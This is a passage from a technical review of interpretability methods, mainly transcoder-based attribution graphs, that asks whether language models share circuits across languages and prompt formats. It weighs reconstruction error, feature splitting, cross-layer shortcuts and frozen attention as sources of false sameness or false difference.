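Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model finds the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and concluded that "very similar circuits" drive all three answers. They divided the computation into an operation (find the opposite), an operand (small) and an output language. In their diagram, multilingual features for the operation and the operand lead to multilingual "say large" features. Features specific to each language, such as one for an opening quotation mark in French, then help select the word.

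The three pruned graphs behind this diagram overlap moderately, with only 10 of the 27 multilingual features appearing in all three. Lindsey and colleagues do not report the transcoder's error for each language separately. Its average error of 21.7 per cent is for the whole test text, so the error on French and Chinese could be much higher.

They then changed one part at a time in the underlying model:

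| Part changed | Features suppressed | Features put in their place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonym features, in the middle layers at the final token | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | Early features for size, at the word for "small" | Features for heat from an English prompt with "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
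| Output language | Features that detect the language, in the first few layers at the final token | The same kind of features for another language | The same answer in the other language |

These swaps are much better evidence than the overlap. The synonym features came from an English prompt, but the model answered the French prompt with a French synonym, so its later layers must be able to combine an operation taken from English with a French context. This conclusion doesn't depend on what the French error vectors contain, because the underlying model's own MLPs did the later computation, including the parts the transcoder fails to reconstruct. Lindsey and colleagues also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to suit the results.

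However, to swap the operation, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features unnaturally high, at six times their activation on the synonym prompt. The answer changed at about four times the synonym-prompt activation in all three languages, as expected if the model uses the features similarly in each, though three prompts are a small sample. An intervention that strong could also override a second route to the answer. If the model normally finds *grand* partly through a French-only route that the transcoder misses, the swap could still work. The swap shows that the model can use the shared features in French, but not how much it usually relies on them.

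The strength may be high partly because the synonym and antonym features resemble each other. Every pair of their encoder vectors has a positive inner product, and the lowest inner product between their decoder vectors is only slightly negative. Adding the synonym features may therefore restore some of what suppressing the antonym features removed.

The new operations and operands also came only from English prompts. The same study argues that English has a special position in the model, so it would be useful to know whether features chosen from a French or Chinese graph work as well in English.

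Lindsey and colleagues also measured how the swaps changed other features. After the operation swap, for example, the "say large" features became less active. Some of these changes are weak evidence, because the procedure holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, and before that layer the direct effects agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the change in the model's output as the most important check.

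### Translated paragraphs and the position of English

Lindsey and colleagues compared whole paragraphs with Claude's French and Chinese translations of them and found that feature overlap (intersection over union, IoU) was highest in the middle layers. Features near the input and output were highly specific to one language, which fits the idea that a model first combines tokens into words and finally turns its answer back into tokens of the right language.

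Haiku had more overlap between translations than a smaller model, with especially large gains for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, where the two languages use different scripts. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models generalise more across languages. But each model needs its own transcoder. If Haiku's transcoder reconstructs Chinese text better than the smaller model's does, the measured overlap with Chinese would rise even if both models shared the same amount across languages. A larger dictionary could also lower the overlap through feature splitting. Without the reconstruction error on Chinese text for both models, it is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from the models and how much from their transcoders.

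The evidence that English is the default output language consists of edges in the graphs. The multilingual "say large" features often have stronger direct effects on "big" and "large" than on the corresponding words in other languages, which depend more on features for saying a word in a particular language. Features for an English opening quotation mark also promote "large" indirectly, by suppressing other features that would suppress it.

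Unequal error could produce part of this pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "big" and "grand" each receive a total attribution of 8 in their own graphs. The multilingual features supply 6 in English but 3 in French, where error nodes supply most of the other 5. The multilingual features may then be just as important for "grand", but act through late steps that the transcoder captured in English and missed in French. The double negative is also an indirect path, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that a multi-step path in the graph may not exist in the underlying model.

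The claim that operation, operand and output language are independent is based on interventions. The claims about the pattern by depth and the comparison with the smaller model are based on overlap, and the claim that English is privileged is based on edge weights. Of these, the pattern by depth is the least likely to be distorted by differences in reconstruction error between languages, because unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages provide a baseline at each layer.

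### Addition in a chat, a sum and a citation

In the Haiku study, Lindsey and colleagues also compared formats by tracing the bare sum *calc: 36+59=* and a conversation in which a user asks for a one-word answer to the same sum. They found the same input, addition, lookup and sum features in both graphs. They don't give an overlap score or the reconstruction error for either format, though the conversation has extra markers and words that the transcoder might reconstruct less well.

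One lookup feature in the bare sum responds to adding a number that ends in 6 and one that ends in 9. It was also active in tables, astronomical measurements and citations. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the final 5 comes from adding a 6 and a 9. The citation's graph contained five recognisable features from the simple sums, along with two groups of features about when journals were founded.

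Replacing the lookup feature with one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, consistent with 9 + 9 = 18. This is good evidence that the underlying model uses the lookup step in the citation as well as in a sum, but the claim covers only that step. Lindsey and colleagues say they don't yet know how the model recognises, across such different texts, that it should add and which numbers to use. It could do both in completely different ways in a citation and a sum.

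### Why overlap rises with passage length

The translated paragraphs contained a puzzle, which Anthropic took up in an informal note in September 2025: the longer the passage, the larger the overlap between its translations. The IoU counts a feature as active if it is active anywhere in the passage, and this alone can make it rise. Suppose each feature has a probability p of being active at any given token for reasons unrelated to the meaning. The probability that it is active at least once in n tokens is

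q = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If activations in the two texts are independent, the expected overlap is approximately

q² / (2q − q²) = q / (2 − q)

With p = 0.001, this gives an overlap of 0.01 for passages of 20 tokens and 0.10 for passages of 200, even though the texts have nothing in common.

In their note, Jermyn and Gurnee named two possible sources of such activations besides an imperfect dictionary. A feature might be weakly active because of the model's uncertainty about the text's subject, or it might track something real but irrelevant to the meaning, such as position in the text.

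Last sentences overlapped more than first sentences in translations, and less in unrelated texts. Accumulation alone would not produce either difference, because n is roughly the same for first and last sentences. The result for unrelated texts is also evidence against features for position, because a feature for "near the end of the text" would make unrelated last sentences more alike.

These results rule out accumulation as the whole explanation. Jermyn and Gurnee think that the model understands the text better as it goes on, but a decline in spurious activations over the course of a paragraph would fit too. Suppose that each sentence has 40 features related to its meaning, all of which a translation shares. In the first sentence, each text also has 60 spurious features, 20 of them common to both. In the last sentence, each has 30, with 5 in common:

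| | First sentence | Last sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Translations | 60/140 ≈ 0.43 | 45/95 ≈ 0.47 |
| Unrelated texts | 20/180 ≈ 0.11 | 5/135 ≈ 0.04 |

The overlap moves in the same directions as in the note, although the number of shared meaning features never changes. The decline could come from better understanding or from better reconstruction, and the note includes no activation strengths or errors to help tell these apart. It also includes no interventions and presents its results as charts of distributions. Anthropic asks readers to treat its monthly notes like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

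A researcher who compares the overlap of two language pairs has to use passages of similar length, because overlap measured on whole paragraphs means something different from overlap measured on short prompts.

### Five languages and balanced transcoders

The most extensive study of this kind is *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, which Harrasse, Draye and colleagues published in November 2025 and revised in February 2026. They trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese to find out whether a shared core depends on English dominating the training data.

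Four models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and were trained on web text. Four smaller ones had 4 layers and about 69 million parameters, and were trained on translated children's stories. Within each group, English made up 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the training data, with the rest divided equally among four other languages. A ninth model had 12 layers and was trained only on the other four languages. An existing model, Llama-3.2-1B, served as a comparison.

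They trained a CLT for each model on activations that they sampled equally from the five languages. For each feature, they then counted the text sequences on which it was active in every language. If p_l is the share of these sequences in language l, the feature's language entropy is

H = −Σ_l p_l log p_l

Dividing by log 5 gives a score of 0 for a feature active in only one language and 1 for a feature equally active in all five. A feature active only in French and German, and equally in both, scores about 0.43.

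In the 12-layer models, the average entropy, weighted by how often each feature was active, was low in the first layers, high in the middle and low again near the output. The model without English had the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. Llama-3.2-1B did too, apart from a jump in its last layer, but the 4-layer models did not. The researchers conclude that middle layers can share features across languages without a dominant language, although this may require a minimum model size.

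Entropy is measured for each feature on a general sample of text, so a feature for commas could score close to 1 without helping to translate or answer anything. The score also leaves out whatever the transcoder missed. Suppose multilingual features make up 100 units of a layer's activity, with an entropy of 0.9, and language-specific features make up 40, with an entropy of 0.1. The weighted average is 0.67. If the transcoder fails to learn half of the language-specific features, the average rises to 0.77. Language-specific features are active on less text than multilingual ones, so a small dictionary could well miss more of them.

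The jump in Llama's last layer shows how sensitive the score can be. Harrasse and colleagues suspect that the jump comes from the transcoder's training. Some features in that layer had small activations that barely affected the reconstruction but strongly affected the entropy.

The study's attribution graphs are closer to a direct comparison of prompts. They cover sentences such as *Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four* in all five languages, with features grouped by hand. The middle layers contained multilingual groups in every language when the model had to predict a content word, but most of the groups were specific to one language when it had to predict a preposition. How much the model shares across languages evidently depends on the kind of word it has to predict.

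The pruning thresholds for these graphs are uncertain. The main text describes keeping edges with 95 per cent of the effect, but the appendix gives 85 per cent, and one published figure uses 50 per cent. Anyone repeating the comparison would need to know which setting applies.

### What the study says about error

Harrasse and colleagues give replacement scores for their CLTs only as a range, from 0.75 to 0.8, and don't say which prompts or languages the range covers. They chart explained variance by layer but don't report it by language. Even if all five languages fell within the range, a fifth to a quarter of the path strength in each graph would still start at error nodes.

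Sampling the languages equally removes the most obvious source of bias, but it can't guarantee that the error is equal, for several reasons.

In one of the researchers' measurements, the tokenizer used an average of 1.97 tokens per Arabic word and 1.53 per English word, so the transcoder processed about a fifth fewer Arabic words than English words. By themselves, 89 per cent of the Arabic fragments carried no meaning, compared with 58 per cent of the English ones.

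Related languages can also share features. English, French and German use the same alphabet and have many words in common, so text in any of them can help train a feature for all three. Together they supply 60 per cent of the training tokens, while a feature used only for Arabic can be trained on only 20 per cent.

Finally, the loss sums squared errors without dividing by the size of the MLP outputs. If the outputs have larger norms in one language, improving their reconstruction reduces the loss more, and that language gets a larger share of the dictionary.

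The stopping rule for training doesn't correct any of this. Harrasse and colleagues stopped once a CLT was sparse enough and explained more than 70 per cent of the variance. If the variance is equal in all five languages, a transcoder that explained 78 per cent of it in four languages and 38 per cent in Arabic would average 70 per cent. Nothing in the study suggests that the gap was this large, but readers couldn't detect such a gap from the published average.

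### Repairing Arabic answers

The interventions in this study mostly concern cases where the model failed. In the model trained on 90 per cent English, the graph for the Arabic version of *The opposite of "men" is* lacked a group of features that the researchers call "Men&Women", and the model got the answer wrong. The group was present in the models trained on 50 per cent English or less. When the researchers added the group's features in the first model, it produced the correct Arabic answer.

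The feature group is probably missing in Arabic because the model hardly computed the contrast, rather than because of a gap in the transcoder. The features existed in the dictionary and were active in other languages. Feature activations are computed from the underlying model's true vectors, so an inactive group means that those vectors didn't contain enough of what it detects. Pruning may instead have removed the features, or the model may represent the contrast in Arabic in a way that the transcoder doesn't capture. Both seem less likely because the model gave the wrong answer.

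The repair is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than the swaps in Haiku. The researchers added the decoder vectors of all the features in the group, multiplied by a number chosen by trying values from 1 to 30. They also suppressed features that copy "men" from the prompt, with values down to −30. A vector that promotes "women" strongly enough may produce the right answer even if the model normally processes Arabic and English by different routes. A test of the shared-mechanism claim should also include removing the group on an Arabic prompt that the model answers correctly.

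They also changed the output language by setting the late features of one language to zero and adding those of another from a translated prompt. This moved the word in the new language considerably higher in the model's ranking, but they usually had to change more features or search for the right strength to make it the top prediction. These features therefore influence the output language, but apparently don't determine it on their own.

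Another result suggests that splitting words into several tokens contributes to the Arabic failures. Languages whose words were split more had weaker direct connections from their tokens to the features needed for the answer, with a correlation of −0.82. The researchers calculated these connections from the token vectors at the start of the model, before any MLP had combined the fragments. The calculation therefore leaves out support that reaches the features after the fragments are combined, which is where reconstruction error matters.

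To see what the models lacked, Harrasse and colleagues also finetuned them on Arabic, Chinese or German, finetuned the transcoders on the new activations, and looked for features that had changed. They found most of the large changes in the late layers and interpret them as repairs to the model's handling of the language. But the extra training could also have improved the transcoder. If the new activations came mainly from text in one language, the transcoder could have devoted more of its features to that language, even where the model had stayed the same. Finetuning a transcoder on the original model's activations for the same text would measure this effect.

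Harrasse and colleagues report that between 77 and 89 per cent of the features specific to one language are also specific to another. These percentages are best left aside because they do not fit the definition in the study's appendix, which counts a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences on which it is active are in that language. Under this definition, a feature can be specific to two languages only if the sequences on which it is active divide evenly between them, so the overlap should be close to zero. The percentages must come from a different calculation.

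### Comparisons that avoid transcoders

Several 2026 studies compare wordings, formats or languages using the underlying model's own components, so reconstruction error can't affect the overlap they measure. Their results are a useful guide to how much overlap to expect.

Feldhus and colleagues reworded the instructions of their judging prompts and traced the circuits again. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the original and reworded circuits in Qwen2.5-7B shared 74.9 per cent of their edges. Circuits from two halves of the same data shared only 65 to 70 per cent, so rewording made no more difference than a new sample. When they also renamed the labels of the fields in the prompt, the overlap fell by a further 10 to 25 percentage points, in the worst case to about the level found between different tasks. Renaming field labels can thus alter a circuit considerably,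 even when the language stays the same and no transcoder is used.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compared traces of a Gemma model on a monolingual prompt and a bilingual translation prompt. It found that a large fraction of the incoming signals matched and that two attention heads added connections between the languages.

The broadest comparison comes from de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each format, they estimated how much every MLP unit contributed to the model's answer, using pairs such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, and kept the top 1 per cent:

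| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the units for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the top units for digits are also top units for English. Two random selections of 1 per cent would have an overlap of about 0.005. The models thus share far more top units between formats than chance would produce, though most of the top units differ.

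The models got most of the Italian sums wrong, which complicates the comparison because the overlap mainly describes how they fail. On individual problems, the models tended to use the units for digits more strongly when they answered correctly. When a model barely used these units, its answer in words was almost always wrong, but using them didn't guarantee a correct answer. The researchers confirmed the connection by patching the units' activations. They note that their method identifies which units take part but doesn't show what procedure those units carry out.

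The table lists the evidence for each comparison. In the last two rows, the researchers traced the model's own components, so there is no reconstruction error to report.

| Comparison | Overlap | Error by language or format | Changes made in the underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms in three languages (Lindsey and colleagues) | 20 of 27 multilingual features active on all prompts, 10 in all pruned graphs | None published | Swaps of operation, operand and output language |
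| Translated paragraphs (Lindsey and colleagues) | Highest in the middle layers | None published | None |
| Addition in several formats (Lindsey and colleagues) | Same groups of features, no score | None published | Swap of one lookup feature in a citation |
| First and last sentences (Anthropic, September 2025) | Higher in last sentences of translations | None published | None |
| Five languages (Harrasse and colleagues) | Multilingual features mainly in the middle layers | Replacement score of 0.75 to 0.8, with no breakdown | Changes to language features, repairs of wrong answers |
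| Reworded judging prompts (Feldhus and colleagues) | 74.9% of edges in one case, much less with new field labels | Not applicable | None for the paraphrases |
| Sums in digits and words (de Varda and colleagues) | 0.069 to 0.145 | Not applicable | Patching of the units for digits |

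## Why a small error does not guarantee the same mechanism

Two prompts could have matching graphs but different mechanisms even if the measured reconstruction error were tiny in every language. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with zero error on its training text might have learned a different function from the model's, and so go badly wrong on other text. They hope this is less likely because the training text is varied and the transcoder has to match every layer's output, not only the final answer.

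*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses sorting algorithms to explain the second safeguard. Many algorithms can sort a list, but two that leave the same contents in memory after every step are probably the same algorithm. Two toy models with known mechanisms show that this safeguard can fail for transcoders.

### Memorising what the model computes

Olah's model is a single layer that outputs the absolute value of each number it receives. Two units per number are enough, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a transcoder trained on random inputs found almost exactly these units. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), until it made up 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder now formed a feature that adds this to the output:

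p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The feature is active on p and reproduces it. The model has no such unit and processes p like any other input. Memorising p lowers the sparsity penalty because one active feature replaces three.

With λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature's output at p is (1, 1, 1), so the error there is zero. If the third input drops to 0.5, the model outputs (1, 1, 0.5), but the memorised feature on its own gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Each of the feature's outputs depends on all three inputs, which is not how the model works.

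This could easily affect a comparison between languages. Some passages, such as software licences and famous quotations, appear far more often on the web in English than in translation. A transcoder might use a memorised feature for the English text and general features for the French translation. The two graphs would then differ even if the model processed both texts the same way.

As a possible remedy, Olah added a penalty for the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's, which almost completely removed the memorised feature. He calls the work very preliminary and doesn't think a transcoder should match the Jacobian perfectly, because some of a layer's sensitivities are side effects of neurons that serve several features. Real transcoders seem far from a perfect match. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a cosine similarity of about 0.3 in Gemma 3 4B.

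### Skipping steps

A CLT has another way to depart from the model, since its early features can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates this on a two-layer model with weights that the researchers set by hand. The model receives four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). In other words, it checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d:

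e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The first layer computes e, f, g and h. One of e and f is 1 if the first pair differs, and one of g and h is 1 if the second pair does. The second layer computes i, which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the outputs perfectly. The second-layer PLT read the intermediate values e to h, as the model does. The CLT activated no second-layer features. Eight of its first-layer features formed a lookup table, in which four features each detected one of the four inputs with a true answer and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. A graph from this CLT would show one step from the inputs to the answer, but the model cannot compute the answer without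 its second-layer neuron.

A simplified version of the shortcut has zero error but computes i differently from the model. Its four lookup features have the form ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3), one for each combination of signs, and their sum equals i on all 16 inputs. But on an input outside the training set, a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1, the model gives e = 2 and i = 1, while the lookup features sum to 0.

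The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it increases little when a feature writes to more layers. The penalty depends on the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined into one. Four decoder vectors of length 1 have a joint length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features with one such vector each have a total length of 4. The tanh in the penalty widens the gap. If c times the activation is 1, the penalty is tanh(2) ≈ 0.96 for the single feature and 4 × tanh(1) ≈ 3.05 for the four separate ones. Designs that only limit the number of active features don't penalize the extra decoder vectors at all.

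It's less clear that the sparsity penalty explains the result in the toy model. The trained CLT had about two active features per input. The model's own five neurons, used as features, would average 1.25 active per input, provided a constant term made up for the averages that the researchers subtracted before training. The experiment therefore shows that training can end in a shortcut, but not that the shortcut was the sparsest solution available.

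### What flattening does to a comparison

Repeating information across layers, as in the chain of Copenhagen features that the CLT merged in the analogy with Zagreb, can keep it from fading. In many models, the residual stream's norm grows exponentially from layer to layer, so older information becomes relatively weaker unless later layers amplify it. Merging features that only repeat the same information loses little.

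But Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other only in the PLT graph, and this looks like more than repetition. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the underlying model works this way too, the CLT is unfaithful here. The average path is shorter in the CLT graph (2.3 steps) than in the PLT graph (3.7), but we can't tell from these averages how much of the difference comes from merging repetition and how much from skipping computation.

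Flattening can make two different mechanisms look the same. The toy task has another two-step solution:

i = ReLU(1 − ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(−a − b) − ReLU(c + d) − ReLU(−c − d))

The original model detects pairs that differ, while this one detects pairs that match and blocks the answer if there is one. They agree on all 16 inputs. Suppose a language model used the first method on English prompts and the second on French ones. A CLT with the lookup features could give the same path for both, from the inputs through one feature to the answer. It would need other features to reproduce the different intermediate values, but pruning would remove them because they wouldn't influence the answer. The two pruned graphs would then match, with no reconstruction error.

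The evidence that this happens in real language models is preliminary. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while PLTs trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs of Gemma-2 (2B), nearly all of the CLT features' contribution to the top token came from the first two layers, while the PLT features' contribution was spread evenly across layers. Shortcuts would produce both patterns, but so would harmless merging, because everything an early CLT feature writes to later layers counts as that feature's contribution.

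The MIT software licence is a more telling case. Gemma-2 (2B) continues it with "sell" after *publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or*. In the PLT graph, this prediction came partly from general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against these features changed the prediction to "selling", and a similar change worked on an invented licence. The researchers found no such features in the CLT graph, where the prediction came mostly from individual tokens, as if the model had memorised the text.

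Someone comparing the licence with an ordinary list of verbs would therefore find a shared grammatical step with the PLTs but not with the CLT. So flattening can hide a shared mechanism as well as suggest one that doesn't exist. The steering results favour the PLT account because they show that these features affect the model's output on both kinds of text. But the PLTs may still have added intermediate steps that the model doesn't use. The two sets of transcoders also came from different developers, so the cross-layer design may not be the only cause of the difference.

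### Small changes with the wrong effects

Researchers can't directly observe the true mechanism of a real language model, but they can test whether a replacement model responds to changes as the original does. Ameisen and colleagues call this property mechanistic faithfulness. They made the same change at one token position in the local replacement model and the underlying model, with attention patterns frozen in both, and compared the effects on later layers.

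One layer after the change, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures fit together. If two vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared distance between them is

1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

The predicted effect was probably about the right size at first but pointed in a somewhat wrong direction. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers. The direction gradually got worse, and the size could become wildly wrong.

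Ameisen and colleagues give two explanations. One is that errors compound from layer to layer. They also suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators distort the sizes. If a change doubles the length of the residual stream vector, the original model divides by the new length, so the next layer receives a vector of the usual size. The local replacement model still divides by the old length, so its next layer receives a vector twice as long.

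Larger cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) had lower reconstruction error, but they reproduced the direction of effects slightly less well and their size clearly less well. This is the most direct evidence from a language model that reducing the error doesn't necessarily bring the mechanism closer to the model's own. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) were no real improvement. Their effects had similar directions and a smaller error after one layer, but the errors then built up slightly faster in the largest PLTs.

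The same research also reports many successful interventions, but those were a coarser test. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole group of features, checked only whether other groups became more or less active, and chose the layer where the effect was largest. A graph can pass such a test and still be wrong about individual features several layers later. When two prompts share a long chain of features, the individual links are therefore more trustworthy than the chain as a whole.

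### Many features for one concept

Even a faithful graph can make one mechanism look like several. The twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" had no feature common to all of them. If the transcoder had six narrow "say during" features and each prompt activated two of them at random, two prompts would share none of these features 40 per cent of the time, even with zero reconstruction error.

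A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. A question about Boston would activate this feature but the same question about New York would not, even if the model processed both cities the same way.

A test on a known mechanism suggests how narrow features can be. In 2023 Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien worked out how GPT-2 small completes *The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17* with a later year. Certain MLP neurons raise the scores of years after the one in the prompt and lower those of earlier years. Goodfire, an interpretability company, traced this prompt with its own CLT in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. The replacement model had a token accuracy of 59 per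 cent, so by that measure the CLT was about as good as Anthropic's.

Many of the features clearly concerned large or later numbers, but they split the task differently than the neurons did. One influential feature promoted years above 60 whatever the year in the prompt. Another affected the prediction only when the prompt's year was between 06 and 14, and a third only when it was 11. Graphs for 1711 and 1745 would probably share the first feature, which does little to compare years, but not the narrow ones. A reader might conclude that the model treats each range of years as a special case. Goodfire selected the features from a single prompt and suggests that combining several prompts might reveal a cleaner circuit.

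Grouping features by hand can correct for feature splitting. If all six hypothetical "during" features go into one group, every prompt in the example contains that group and the false difference disappears. But the grouping depends on the question. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes group features that are active in similar contexts, and sometimes those with similar outputs or connections. They also include features with several meanings if one meaning fits; for example, their "Michael Jordan" group has a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

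Grouping features under one label can therefore make different mechanisms look the same. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for adding 6 and 9. They made this mistake even in arithmetic, where they could check each feature on every two-digit sum. With the wrong label, 36 + 59 and 32 + 53 would seem to share a step, but the model actually looks up 6 + 9 for the first and 2 + 3 for the second. The researchers expect such mistakes to be worse in ordinary language, and give the example of "notions of largeness", a label that may cover several specialised roles and is the kind the antonym comparison relies on.

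Automatic grouping would at least apply the same rule to both prompts. *ADAG* (2026) describes each feature by how much of its activation comes from each prompt token and how much it contributes to each possible output. Two features with similar profiles probably have similar roles, even if they are active on different words. To compare translations this way, researchers would still have to decide which French token corresponds to which English one.

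### What frozen attention leaves out

Attribution graphs don't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another, and for some prompts that is the whole question. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three options: (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered B. The graph traced this answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)" and to the letter itself, but it doesn't explain how the model knew that 1945 was right.

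If a line added above the options gives the answer as B, the model could copy the letter instead of recalling the date. Its graph might still have the same path from "B" to the output, so the two formats would appear to share a circuit even though the model chose the answer differently in each. The reconstruction error could be small on both prompts. The perturbation tests described above would not expose the difference either, because they also keep attention frozen.

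Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. Before normalisation, the attention score between two positions is a product of their residual stream vectors with a fixed matrix between them. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + bias and error terms

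Here a_i and v_i are the activations and vectors of features at the position that attends, and b_j and v_j are the activations and vectors of features at the position it may attend to. Each term is the amount by which one pair of features raised or lowered the score. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each attention head contributed to each edge of the graph.

On the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads responded to "correct answer" features on the text of option B, more strongly when the context called for a choice between options. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. The method also supported an earlier guess that, on the French antonym prompt, a limited set of heads turns "small" into "large", partly in response to "opposite" features at the final position. When the researchers suppressed those features,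 the model began to suggest French words close in meaning to *petit*, such as *peu* and *faible*. A direct test of a shared mechanism would check whether the same heads and feature pairs turn "small" into "large" on the English prompt.

A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that two prompts share a mechanism, partly because the method explains each position's attention score separately, while the attention a position receives also depends on the other positions' scores. Suppose position B, one of three, has a score of 2 on both prompts, for identical reasons. If the other two positions score 0 on the first prompt, B receives 79 per cent of the attention among the three. If they score 2 on the second, B receives only a third. Researchers still have to look for such competing positions by hand.

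Reconstruction error also limits how much of an attention score named features can explain. If named features supply 90 per cent of what matters at each of the two positions, pairs with a named feature on both sides supply only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the score. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens. They also had to use sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so effects that pass through an MLP are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt studied.

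Later work has made attention easier to study, but fully explaining it is still not routine. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that extra training can concentrate a model's attention. Accounting for 90 per cent of the attribution in ten graphs took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained model than in GPT-2. But those graphs describe the retrained model, which may not work like the original. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) gives a method for dividing attention scores into interpretable parts, but describes the field as lacking tools for this. *DifFRACT* (June 2026) leaves explaining attention to future work.

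Finding the same head in both graphs doesn't prove that the prompts share a mechanism either. A head can behave quite differently on a broad range of text than on a specific dataset, according to an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that introduces a tool for inspecting heads.

### Which way the failures push

These problems don't cancel out, because each affects some measures of overlap more than others:

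| Problem | Usual bias | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised features | False difference | A common wording has its own feature, and its translation doesn't |
| Cross-layer shortcuts | Either | Skipping can hide different steps or a shared one |
| Perturbation mismatch | Unclear | Long chains may be wrong on one prompt or both |
| Feature splitting | False difference | One step uses different features on different prompts |
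| Grouping by hand | False sameness | One label covers features with different roles |
| Frozen attention | False sameness | The graphs leave out why the model attended where it did |

Memorisation and splitting affect counts of individual features most, so a low count of shared features is weak evidence that the model uses separate mechanisms. Comparing labelled diagrams can instead overstate sharing, because grouping features and freezing attention both make the diagrams more alike. In the antonym study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, only 10 of 27 multilingual features appeared in all three pruned graphs, which may understate how much of the mechanism is shared across English, French and Chinese. The study's single diagram for all three languages may overstate it.

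## Tests that show whether the underlying model shares the circuit

The overlap between two graphs can be higher or lower than the overlap between the mechanisms behind them. Further measurements can show which is more likely. Some need only more graphs, while others change activations in the underlying model or avoid transcoders. Each rules out only some explanations for an overlap.

### Comparing prompts with similar error

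The easiest precaution is to report the normalised error at each layer and the completeness score for every prompt's graph, then compare prompt pairs within groups that have similar values. Suppose graphs for an English prompt and its Arabic translation overlap less than graphs for two English paraphrases. If the gap disappears among pairs with similar error, error was probably its cause. If the gap remains, the amount of error can't explain it, although a difference in what the errors contain still could.

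Arabic prompts with low error may be unusual, for example because they use only very common words. A researcher can also choose English prompts whose rare words or odd spellings make their error as high as in Arabic. The overlap between paraphrases of these prompts shows how much this much error lowers overlap within one language.

Researchers sometimes use the accuracy of the replacement model to rule out a poor transcoder, but this only works if the error terms are off. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, studied language models that store facts from conversations for later use. They used per-layer transcoders (PLTs) to trace three steps in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters:

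- Write extracts facts from a conversation.
- Manage decides whether to add, update or delete a stored fact, or leave it alone.
- Read answers a question from the stored facts.

In the smallest model, switching off the ten most recurrent Manage features changed the probability of the model's answer by 0.259 more than switching off random features from the same layers. For Write and Read, the differences were only 0.004 and 0.012. Mao and colleagues concluded that small models have a working circuit for managing memories before they have one for the facts.

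Mao and colleagues tested the alternative explanation that the smallest model's transcoders capture Manage well and the other two steps badly. They compared the replacement model with the original on 50 prompts for each combination of step and model size. The two agreed on the top token 97.3 to 98.7 per cent of the time, and the average KL divergence was below 0.003.

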